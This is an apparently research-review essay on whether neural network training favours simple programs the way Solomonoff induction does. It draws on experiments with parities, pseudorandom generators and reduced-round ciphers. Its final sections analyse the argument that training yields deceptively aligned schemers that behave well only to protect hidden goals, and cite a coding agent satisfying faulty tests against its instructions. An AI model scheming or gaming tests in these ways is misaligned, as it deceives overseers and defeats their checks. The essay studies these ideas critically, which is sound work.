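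At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with the bits in a product of k bits is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 1 this does not shrink with n, while for k = 4 and n = 100 it is about a thousandth. Once the network has put large weights on x₁, the product x₁x₂ gives a clear signal about x₂, much as a single bit does at the start. The same then happens for x₃ and x₄. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 input bits and 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group of bits.

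The conjecture has been proved only for certain rules with Gaussian inputs, for two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. It also allows for rare exceptions in which the weights of the products happen to cancel. Barzilai and Shamir proved part of the lower bound more generally. They showed that if the inputs are Gaussian and the rule's simplest component has degree k ≥ 2, ordinary SGD with the correlation loss needs about n^(k−1) steps to make its first progress. Reusing examples or transforming the labels can reduce this number.

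Learning in stages also occurs in very simple networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a rule that sums two ReLU units. The network first finds the direction midway between them, which gives a strong linear signal, and later separates them using a weaker quadratic signal. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends staircase-like rules such as the first one in the table to deeper networks, which can build new features from a few earlier ones.

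Many natural tasks probably have such intermediate steps. Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising an object in a photograph. The object is correlated with whether the scene is outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to pick up some correlation with that pixel and can start learning from there. A parity of many random bits offers no such partial success, because the parity of any other subset of the bits, even one that differs by a single bit, predicts the label no better than chance.

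Ranking rules by leap can give the opposite order from ranking them by description length. With 100 input bits, specifying the four in x₁x₂x₃x₄ takes about 22 bits of information, since there are 3,921,225 possible sets. The four-step staircase in the first row of the table also requires their order, which takes about 4.6 more bits. The single product has a slightly shorter description, so Solomonoff induction would give it more weight before seeing any data. Solomonoff induction would need only a few dozen examples to identify either rule. SGD should learn the staircase about 10,000 times faster than the product.

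What a network learns early therefore affects what it can learn later. A network that has learned x₁x₂x₃ has large weights on those bits and should be able to learn x₁x₂x₃x₄ quickly, whereas a randomly initialized network must find all four bits at once. Abbe and colleagues describe this as an adaptive curriculum, although their theorem covers only the stages of learning one fixed rule, not training that moves from one rule to another.

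Exact Bayesian updating has no such effect. After a set of independent examples, the weight of each rule is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the observed labels under that rule, and this product does not depend on the order of the examples. Nor does it depend on whether a similar rule fitted the earlier examples well, because a Bayesian learner considers every rule from the start and never has to find one through another.

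## Experiments with networks on short but hard rules

Most proofs about gradient descent concern very long inputs, artificial noise or specially designed networks, so they don't establish how ordinary networks behave at sizes researchers can train. In the experiments below, short programs generate the data, so Solomonoff induction would need few examples. The experiments measure how much training a network needs and how quickly that amount grows as the rule gets harder.

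### Sparse parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities, where the hidden subset contains only k of the n input bits. They tried n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4. Their fifteen main designs included two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, networks with polynomial units, and a network with a single sine-shaped unit. Each step of SGD used a fresh batch of 1 to 1,024 random examples.

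Every design solved all of these problems within 100,000 steps, reaching perfect accuracy on 8,192 new examples. The criterion was lenient, since a design passed if 5 of 25 runs succeeded at one of four learning rates. Small transformers also passed, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped to 100 percent. Barak and colleagues give evidence that the network was not finding the right subset by random search, although the sudden jump makes it look that way. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of their million repeated runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received.

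Their own explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal from the first step. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is slightly stronger for the weights on the hidden subset than for the others, by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging over roughly n^(k−1) examples is enough to detect this difference (about 27,000 examples for n = 30 and k = 4). Each step strengthens the right weights a little, but accuracy barely changes until those weights dominate.

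An ideal learner would need far less data. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, so 25 random examples would almost certainly rule out all the wrong subsets.

On these small problems, the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k, which is close to the limit for statistical-query learners. The growth became steeper at larger n, so extrapolating from the small problems underestimates the number of steps needed. Wider networks learned faster only up to a point.

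The size of the subset strongly affects whether networks succeed. The networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which failed at around n = 30, had to find a random subset, typically of about 15 bits. Describing such a subset takes about 30 bits, compared with about 15 bits for a subset of size 4. Solomonoff induction would need only about 15 more examples for the larger subset, but the networks went from reliable success to chance accuracy.

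### Intermediate steps and graded tasks

Networks can learn much larger parities if the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, used 64-bit inputs and subsets of 8, 16 and 32 bits. They split each parity into a tree of two-bit parities. For the subset {1, 4, 6, 9}, the model could compute the parity of bits 1 and 4 and that of bits 6 and 9, and then combine the two. Their one-layer transformer failed when the loss depended only on the final answer, but succeeded when it also covered every intermediate result. They proved that a single gradient update can be enough if training supplies the correct result of each earlier step.

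The intermediate results make the search much smaller. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. With the tree, each step only requires finding the right pair among at most 94 earlier values, so there are at most 4,371 possibilities per step.

However, only someone who already knows the hidden subset can supply these intermediate results. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can represent and carry out the rule, and that the obstacle in ordinary training is finding it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar benefit for the parity of all the input bits, where the intermediate results don't reveal a hidden subset because there is none.

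Training on gradually harder tasks can help as much. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning a transformer on parity took 120 samples when the problems gradually became deeper or the hints gradually became fewer, compared with about 1.1 million samples without such a progression.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) combines graded tasks with intermediate tokens. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head trained on parities that grew over 20 phases, and with each phase it could produce more intermediate tokens before answering. Its accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. With the graded tasks alone, accuracy fell steadily as the parities grew, and a network trained directly on the hardest task without intermediate tokens stayed at 50 percent. No run combined intermediate tokens with direct training, so the comparison doesn't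 show what the tokens would achieve by themselves.

In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a network first learns to write out every step. Training then shortens the written steps in phases, with the aim of getting the network to give the answer directly. The network has a fixed unit that turns even numbers into 0 and odd numbers into 1, so part of the rule is built in before training.

These schemes need a teacher who knows the subset, but *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) describes one that does not. Each input has 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and the subset contains 7 of them. About one input in a hundred comes from a sparse distribution, in which one bit on average is −1 and the rest are +1. If exactly one bit is −1, the label shows whether that bit belongs to the subset. Training on the sparse inputs first reduced the number of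 both examples and steps needed. Anyone can pick out the sparse inputs, but uniformly random 100-bit data would almost never include one.

*A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a blog post from August 2026, presents a result by two researchers, Kaarel and Dmitry, about exact Bayesian learning over a network's weights. Under certain scalings of the prior, and with other caveats, such learning needs little data for any function that a small circuit computes. A reader asked whether the result covers the parity of 1,000 bits, which takes about 2,000 gates. The answer was yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. The architecture and the target are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the learner searches rather than from preferences built into the network.

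The comments also informally describe unfinished experiments on networks that must output the parities of smaller groups of bits as well as the parity of all the bits. For 8 bits, some learning of the full parity appeared in the first layer. For 16 bits, the network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit parities in its early layers and then combined them. These results fit the theory of learning in stages.

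### Pseudorandom number generators

Many programs produce random-looking numbers with a linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the one before:

next = (a · current + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from many such generators. The test sequences used new values of a and c, so the network had to work out each generator from the sequence itself. With a fixed modulus m, two-layer transformers reached perfect accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. When the modulus was also new, the task required at least three layers, and six-layer networks handled moduli up to about 2^16 with lower accuracy.

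The networks exploit a weakness of these generators. If m is a power of two and the sequence has the longest possible period, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and the k-th lowest every 2^k. Tao and colleagues examined a one-layer network trained with m = 2,048. Once it has 128 earlier numbers, it copies the seven lowest bits from the number 128 steps back and uses other earlier numbers to work out the remaining four. Its accuracy therefore rises in jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

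This method uses far more data than necessary. The sequence length the networks needed grew as about m^(1/4), so every four extra bits in m double it. With a known modulus of this type, three consecutive numbers are enough. Suppose that m = 16 and the sequence begins 1, 8, 11. The differences are 7 and 3, and multiplying one difference by a must give the next, modulo 16. So a must be 5, since 7 × 5 = 35 leaves remainder 3. Then c must be 3, and the next number is 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which leaves remainder 10.

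Permuted congruential generators hide the same kind of sequence by shifting, mixing and rotating the bits of each number, then outputting only part of the result. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) trained transformers on these generators with moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22. To exceed 90 percent accuracy, the network needed about ½√m outputs, or 1,024 for m = 2^22. For that modulus, the network had 52 million parameters and the training set had about 5.4 billion tokens. On a simpler generator with m = 2^16 that output only one bit of each number, accuracy still reached 95 percent by the 256th output.

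For moduli of 2^20 or more, training from random weights failed within the 75,000-step budget. At m = 2^20, accuracy was only 4 percent at the 640th output. Training succeeded when the network started from weights learned on a smaller modulus, and it worked best when the early training data also included a few sequences from a smaller modulus. The network had learned to group numbers by patterns in their bits, and this grouping was useful for moduli of every size. An exact Bayesian learner would not have needed the generators with smaller moduli.

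None of these generators is cryptographically secure. Tao and Barkeshli report that Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack in 2020 on the default generator of the numerical library NumPy, a permuted generator with a 128-bit state. An attacker who knows the multiplier, modulus and permutation can recover the hidden state from 64 outputs with at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. If the trend for transformers continued to a 128-bit state, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs.

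The tested generators are also very small. A modulus of 2^22 allows only about four million hidden states, few enough to search even if the generator had no other weakness. The congruential structure also helps the network, which can learn the low bits first because they are easier to predict than the high ones. A secure generator has no easily predicted bits, since an efficient test could use them to tell its output from random. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators to future work.

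### Ciphers with few rounds

A block cipher encrypts a message by repeating a simple scrambling operation, called a round, using material from the key. Its program is a loop, so researchers can make the rule much harder to learn by adding rounds, with almost no change in its description length.

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a network on pairs of encrypted messages from Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. The network had to distinguish random pairs from pairs whose original messages differed in a chosen way. According to *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025), the network could do this after 8 rounds of encryption, and Gohr used it to attack 11 rounds. In *Survey*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues found 238 citations of Gohr's paper by February 2025. The best networks for Speck32/64 now reach 9 rounds, one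 more than Gohr's.

*NeuralCPA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on many ciphers in a setting where the attacker chooses the messages. The table compares some of its results with published attacks listed in *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Cipher | Rounds in the full cipher | Accuracy of the trained networks | Rounds covered by published attacks |
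|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 100% at 2 rounds, 52% at 3 | 7 |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 64–69% at 3 rounds | 7 |
| PRESENT-80 | 31 | 82–89% at 7 rounds, 61–69% at 8, 51% at 9 | 29 |
| KATAN32 | 254 | 65–71% at 55 rounds, 56–58% at 60, 51% at 65 | 124 |

Ge and Wang (2026), in *Improved Related-Key Differential Neural Distinguishers for SPN Block Ciphers*, found a similar fall in accuracy on PRESENT. They gave the network four pairs at a time, encrypted under keys with a known relation. Its accuracy was 95.6 percent at 7 rounds, 72.0 percent at 8 and 53.7 percent at 9.

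The published attacks in the table are too slow to run. The one on AES takes about 2^99 steps. But Fluri and colleagues also cite attacks that take about 2^16 steps on 5 rounds of AES and about 2^40 on 6 rounds. A network that is barely better than chance at 3 rounds therefore falls short of what efficient algorithms can do. The rule is still easy for a specialised method at 5 rounds, as parities are for Gaussian elimination, but nobody has a practical attack at 10 rounds. Network accuracy is close to 50 percent in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

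### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to carry out Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Transformers and four types of recurrent network, each in three sizes, learned to predict the next symbol. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million in all. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on such data is a version of the Solomonoff mixture with limits on running time and program length.

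Larger networks predicted better. Since nobody can compute the ideal predictions, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs that produced the sequences. Every network's loss was below the bound, although the bound is loose. Errors grew with the length of the program. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on separate algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

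A second experiment used sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. An efficient algorithm makes the best possible predictions for these sequences. The largest transformer matched that algorithm on sequences of 256 bits, but transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length.

These results show that a network can approximate the weighted vote of many simple programs. They provide little evidence about hard rules, because random programs almost never produce such rules. If the seven instructions were equally likely, a particular ten-instruction program would appear about once in 282 million attempts, and a cipher needs many more instructions. Grau-Moya and colleagues adjusted the frequencies to obtain more interesting programs, but not nearly enough to make ciphers common. Li and Teng's theorem shows that a predictor can have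 a nearly perfect average loss on such data and still fail on a particular rare source.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Let X be a random dataset. Consider every program P that assigns a probability to each possible dataset and can also generate samples, both within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

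|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy of X is the second term for P*. For coin flips, the best program is very short and nearly all the bits are entropy. For endless repetitions of 01, both quantities are small. Epiplexity is high only if a long program reduces the number of bits needed to encode the data by more than its own length.

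Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with trained networks. Storing every weight would overstate the amount of structure, so they describe the training run instead. Their simpler method takes the loss on each new example just before the network trains on it, subtracts the final network's loss on that example, and adds up the differences. This sum is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 2 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is 500,000 bits.

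This method is a heuristic and does not give a strict bound. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network. The estimate is then the number of bits needed to send those samples to someone who has a copy of the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long. On the datasets in the paper, the simpler method usually gave estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked the datasets alike. For both methods, Finzi and colleagues choose the network size and the amount of training that give the shortest total description for a given amount of computation.

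They proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity. Suppose the generator turns a random seed of k bits into n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage any efficient test has in telling its output from uniformly random bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the entropy is more than n − 2 − nε and the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant. As in Fortnow's theorem, no efficient model does noticeably better than the uniform distribution, whose program has about c bits, so a longer program adds more bits than it saves in encoding the data. Epiplexity thus reflects what an efficient learner can gain from the data, while K^t also counts structure that only a slow search could find.

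Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits specify any of them. The network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with 100 million training tokens for each rule. Under rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the epiplexity was low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. Under rule 30, training made no progress and the data scored as noise.

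Description length cannot explain the difference, because it is almost the same for all three rules. Rule 30 is also not an example of the cryptographic gap, since a program could quickly find the right rule by trying all 256 on one example, using fewer than 800,000 cell updates. The high score for noise reflects the limits of training a transformer, and the estimate would change if the search included other kinds of learner. The number of steps also matters. With 8 steps instead of 48, a transformer learned to predict rule 30 forwards as well as possible, but did not learn to recover the starting row from the final one.

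The order of the data can change the estimate too. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the final position from the moves is simple, but inferring the moves from the position requires more knowledge of the game. At larger computing budgets, putting the position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. A short program converts either format into the other, so their ordinary description lengths are nearly equal.

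### Finding rules by reasoning and running code

A model can learn a rule by gradient descent on labelled examples, but a trained language model can also reason about the problem, then write and run a program to solve it. For instance, given enough examples of a parity, it can find the subset by Gaussian elimination.

The two routes store the rule in different places. A model that uses elimination has general knowledge of the method in its weights, but the subset appears only in its working or in its program's output, so its weights need not change. The routes can also be combined, since a model that has found the subset could calculate the intermediate results that Kim and Suzuki used and train another network on them.

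Fluri and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on 191 cryptographic schemes. A model received the source code and could query a separate program that held the secret key. It then had to submit an attack that worked against fresh keys. Each of the five models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. For the other 142 schemes, the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, broke about 36 percent of the easiest scaled-down versions, 17 percent of the hardest, and 9 percent at full strength.

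Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength, but only two of the 14 had real design flaws. Ten had programming errors in the reference code, and two had gaps in their specifications. One of the two with design flaws was SpoC, an encryption scheme from a US standards competition. Two models independently noticed that it skips an initial scrambling step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Two queries were then enough to recover the whole 128-bit key. The models found this flaw by reading the program, and it is hard to see how gradient descent on ordinary input-output pairs would have found it.

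Reasoning therefore extends what a trained system can learn, potentially to any rule that can be learned efficiently. These rules include parities, congruential generators and AES with 5 rounds, but not a secure pseudorandom function. The proof that converts a learner into a test applies to any process that takes feasible time, even if a model reasons for days and runs its own programs. If such a model predicted the function's outputs, the function would not have been pseudorandom, as was the case with SpoC.

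## The argument that training favours the goal with the shortest description

Some AI safety researchers use a preference for short descriptions to predict which goals an AI system will acquire. They are concerned about a system that performs perfectly in training while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. During training it behaves exactly like a system with the intended goal, so the data do not favour either. Which of them emerges depends on which solutions training favours when several fit equally well. The shortest-goal argument assumes that training, like Solomonoff induction, favours those with short descriptions.

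### The premises

The best-known version comes from a talk by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that training will by default produce "deceptively aligned" systems, which behave well in training only because this protects some other goal. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many different goals lead a capable system to behave equally well in training. Almost any long-term goal will do, provided the system understands that training would change it if it behaved badly.
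2. Among algorithms that fit the training data equally well, training favours those with shorter descriptions.
3. All these systems need about the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so any difference in length comes from the goal.
4. The intended goal is complicated, and some unintended goals have much shorter descriptions. "Collect gold coins over the long term" might be one.
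5. Training therefore tends to produce a system with an unintended goal.

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are varied enough to expose simple mistakes. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen because the gold coin was always there. Moving the coin during training corrects that error, but varying the tasks does not help against a deceptive system, which knows what its developers want and does it throughout training.

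The argument then compares three designs. The first has the intended goal written into it, so its description must include the whole goal. The second contains a pointer to something in its knowledge of the world, such as "whatever this person wants", and the pointer must be precise enough to work in every case. The third, the deceptive design, contains only the shortest long-term goal available and infers that it should behave well for now. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer while the third stays the same length.

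One objection is that the deceptive system must also locate the developers' wishes in its knowledge of the world, so it seems to need the same pointer. Hubinger answers that the system infers what to do each time it runs, which takes computing time but no extra code. A preference for fast algorithms would then count against deception. Hubinger expects this to help little, citing a machine-translation experiment in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new data. Levin's measure would not help much either, because it would penalise a deceptive system that took twice as many steps by only one bit.

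Hubinger also presents premise 4 as a counting argument, in which far more goals can motivate deception than can motivate honest good behaviour. Under the universal prior, counting goals and measuring the lengths of their descriptions give similar answers. A set of 1,024 goals with 100-bit descriptions has the same total weight as a single goal with a 90-bit description. This equivalence holds only if each extra bit halves a goal's weight.

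Hubinger calls the talk a simplified story and says that researchers do not understand well what training favours. The difference in description length is also unknown. If the intended goal's description is 10 bits longer, the universal prior favours the unintended goal by about 1,000 to 1, and Hubinger suggests that modest changes to training might make up for that. If it is 10,000 bits longer, developers might have to redesign training altogether.

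### What "simple" means for a network

Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm it carries out. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" in *Simplicity arguments*, part of a report on deceptive systems. If we worked out what a large, messy network does and wrote a program that does the same, in Python for example, the length of that program would be the network's complexity, however many weights the network has.

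This measure is close to description length and, like it, depends on the choice of language. A language with a built-in command for "what the developers want" would give the intended goal a very short description. Since premise 4 compares a few goals that the data do not separate, the choice of language could decide the result. Carlsmith is unsure whether it does.

Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters, or weights, that the network uses to encode the algorithm. This gives a plausible reason for premise 2. A network has a limited number of weights, so an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for other tasks, which improves performance. Gradient descent would then favour compact algorithms because they help reduce the error, without any built-in preference among programs.

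Another defence of premise 2 concerns networks before training. If we set a network's weights at random, some functions appear far more often than others, and experiments suggest that these functions tend to be simple. A theorem called the Levin bound seems to explain why. It sets an upper limit on a function's probability, and that limit halves with every extra bit of description length. Carlsmith suspects that this result is nearly trivial, because for any probability distribution one can design a code that gives short names to the likely functions, which then count as simple because they are likely. Carlsmith finds the experiments more informative, because they measure simplicity independently, by how well a standard compression method shrinks a function's table of outputs.

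The argument needs the same measure of simplicity in premises 2 and 4. If "simple" means "likely under random weights", premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but nobody has shown that unintended goals are simple in that sense. If it means "short when written as code", premise 4 is more plausible, but premise 2 becomes a claim about networks that needs evidence.

Carlsmith also questions premise 3. A deceptive system has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and this reasoning may need its own weights. In a real network, knowledge, planning and goals may not be separate parts whose lengths can be added up.

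### How much a shorter goal saves

Even if unintended goals are simpler, they may be only slightly simpler. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters that knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and devotes at most 1 percent of its capacity to them. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a goal that didn't use the concept of honesty would free up no more than a millionth of the model's capacity.

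The real saving is probably far smaller, because a deceptive system also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest one. The comparison should therefore count only the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith imagines the model's concepts as entries in a database and the goal as the number of one entry. Entry 15 takes about 4 bits to specify and entry 125,355 takes about 17. Even with 2^50 entries (about 10^15), specifying one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the intended goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest alternative, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters.

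Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how one reads premise 2. If training favours short goals because they free up capacity, 50 parameters in a trillion should make almost no difference to performance. Under the universal prior, however, each bit doubles the odds, so a 50-bit advantage means odds of about 10^15 to 1. If each bit raised the odds by only 10 percent, they would be about 117 to 1. At 1 percent per bit, they would be about 1.6 to 1, which many other influences on training could outweigh.

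So only premise 2 relies on the universal prior. The other premises concern which goals exist, how they affect behaviour and how long their descriptions are. The conclusion that an unintended goal is very likely requires training to prefer short descriptions so strongly that a difference of a few bits produces overwhelming odds. A mild preference supports only the conclusion that simplicity counts somewhat in favour of such goals. Carlsmith holds roughly this view, accepting that deceptive systems can probably have simpler goals but doubting that the difference is large.

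A very strong preference would also have odd consequences. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the shortest long-term goal for a system that knows physics. If only length mattered, training would produce a hydrogen maximiser even if every task had been about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. One could reply that goals are easier to encode if they featured prominently in training, but this would also help the intended goal, since training is full of examples of it. A strong preference also weakens the motive for deception, because a system that behaves well to protect its goal gains nothing if training keeps replacing that goal with shorter ones anyway.

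Hubinger defends premise 2 partly by saying that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, so a learner with the same prior predicts well. Carlsmith points out that this explains a preference for simple beliefs better than a preference for simple goals. A simple theory of physics is more likely to be true, and training rewards true predictions. But there is no true goal for a system to discover, so a preference for simple goals would have to be a side effect of how networks learn facts.

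### Versions that need a weaker preference

A more recent account makes simplicity one influence among several. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the behaviour that training rewards. A motivation gains influence over the system if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, they find three kinds of motivation that do this as well as possible:

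- The system pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- The system has a long-term goal and seeks reward as a means to it. Mallen and Shlegeris, like Carlsmith, call such a system a schemer.
- The system has a patchwork of narrow motivations, each of which earns reward in its own type of situation.

The motivations that developers intended often earn less reward than some unintended ones, because rewards are imperfect. For example, if some of a coding agent's tests contain errors, an agent that ignores its instructions and satisfies the faulty tests earns more reward than an honest one. Training can therefore favour an unintended goal because it fits the training signal better, even if it is no simpler. This conflicts with premise 1, which says that the intended goal fits equally well.

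In their model, Mallen and Shlegeris treat simplicity as one of several "implicit priors", a term for everything apart from rewarded behaviour. They count all the weights that a motivation uses, whereas earlier versions of the argument usually measured only the goal. A single general motivation may need fewer parameters than a patchwork with a separate part for each situation. This kind of simplicity favours both reward-seekers and schemers over a patchwork.

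A preference for short descriptions may also favour reward-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs some way to recognise situations in which it should stop pursuing reward. If no such situation arises in training, that mechanism does nothing useful, and removing it would make the network simpler. A preference for speed also favours reward-seekers, since they can skip the reasoning that connects reward to a distant goal. Counting the possible goals favours schemers, because there are so many long-term goals they could have. Habits acquired from human text may outweigh all of these considerations, as may repeated descriptions of the intended goal in the training material.

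This argument assumes only that, other things being equal, a motivation that uses fewer weights has some advantage. That is a weaker assumption than a universal prior, and it leads to a less definite conclusion. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to find the best-rewarded motivation, and they leave open which kind will emerge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, adds that the model leaves out how a system's own reflection affects its motivations.

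Hubinger's talk also contains an argument for deception that doesn't use description length and applies if the outcome depends on the path training takes. Early in training, a system picks up rough goals that only partly match what the developers want, while its knowledge of the world improves quickly. Eventually it understands what the developers want better than its own goals reflect it. Correcting the goals would take many small steps, each with a small benefit. Extending an existing goal into the distant future is a single change that improves performance at once, because the system then has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards. This argument depends on how much each step reduces the error. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that paths matter little, which is the case where the argument from simplicity applies.

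### Simple functions and the space of weights

The argument that training favours the goal with the shortest description would be much stronger if trained networks behaved like Solomonoff induction. The main reason to think they might is that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For instance, if a unit never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output. A function that leaves more weights free therefore takes up more of the space of possible weights, so a random choice of weights is more likely to produce it.

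Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of networks, compares this with the coin-flip definition of the universal prior. Under that definition, a rule with a 100-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−100), because any flips after the first 100 make no difference. The weights that a function leaves free play the same role as those extra flips.

In 2025 Bushnaq derived an error bound for networks that resembles the one for Solomonoff induction. The learner starts with equal weight on every setting of the network's weights within some range, and updates on the data by Bayes' rule. Let f be any function the network can compute. Its cost C(f) is the number of times one must halve the whole space of weights to reach the volume of the settings that match f. A setting matches f if, on every possible input, its log-probabilities differ from those of f by at most ε bits. After n examples,

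total error of the learner ≤ total error of f + C(f) + nε,

where the errors are expected log losses in bits. Suppose that f restricts 1,000 weights to 1/256 of their range each and leaves all the others free. Each restriction costs 8 bits, so C(f) is 8,000 bits, whether the network has ten thousand weights or a billion.

The bound does not assume that later inputs resemble earlier ones, which makes it relevant to how a system behaves in new situations. But it limits only the total error of a learner that keeps updating, so the learner can still make mistakes just after the situation changes. If an unintended goal matched the intended one throughout training, the bound would not determine which goal the learner would follow at the start of deployment.

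To connect this result to description length, we need to know how C(f) is related to K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. Two claims are involved:

- **If a function fills a large volume, it has a short program.** Given a description of the network's design, one can specify the function in about C(f) bits. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true.
- **If a function has a short program, it fills a large volume.** Bushnaq thinks this is false for networks in general. The definition of a network in the 2025 result is broad enough to include polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and there is little reason to expect those to favour short programs.

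The shortest-goal argument needs the second claim, because premise 4 is that certain goals have short programs and the conclusion is that training will find them. Bushnaq suggests that the claim may hold for designs that can imitate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. An attempted proof for such transformers ran into difficulty because unused weights must not disturb the computation, whatever their values. Preventing that disturbance seemed to multiply the number of bits a program needs by some factor. With a factor of 3, a 100-bit program would be guaranteed only 2^(−300) of the space, far below the 2^(−100) it gets when its bits are chosen by coin flips. The August 2026 result by Kaarel and Dmitry supports the second claim for functions that small circuits compute, but only under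 particular scalings of the prior.

All these results concern exact Bayesian updating, which keeps track of every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. The settings that produce a function could fill a large part of the space and still be hard to reach from a typical starting point. Kolchinsky observed in an online discussion that if ordinary network designs already provide a simplicity prior, the hard part is to sample from that prior among the settings that fit the data, which is what training has to do.

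Some experiments suggest that gradient descent comes close to Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent produced a given function with how often random weights that fitted the training data produced it. The two frequencies were similar, and Hubinger uses this result as evidence that the path of training matters little. The result links the Bayesian theory to ordinary training for the tasks tested, but it does not prove that the link holds for every function.

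The prior itself depends on design choices. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) found a preference for simple functions in untrained networks and traced it to components such as ReLU units and layer normalisation. Other components can produce a preference for any chosen level of complexity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, 2025) adjusted this preference by learning new activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output) and found tasks on which the usual preference for simplicity is not the best one. A universal prior favours short programs on every task, so a preference that changes with the activation function must be more limited.

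### Deep learning as a search for programs

Program synthesis means searching for a program that explains some data. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because gradient descent does this efficiently, finding simple algorithms made of reusable parts.

The clearest evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. It trained on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised their sums, but did no better than chance on other pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on those pairs jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers examined the weights and found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle. It added two numbers by adding their angles, then gave the highest score to the answer whose angle matched the sum.

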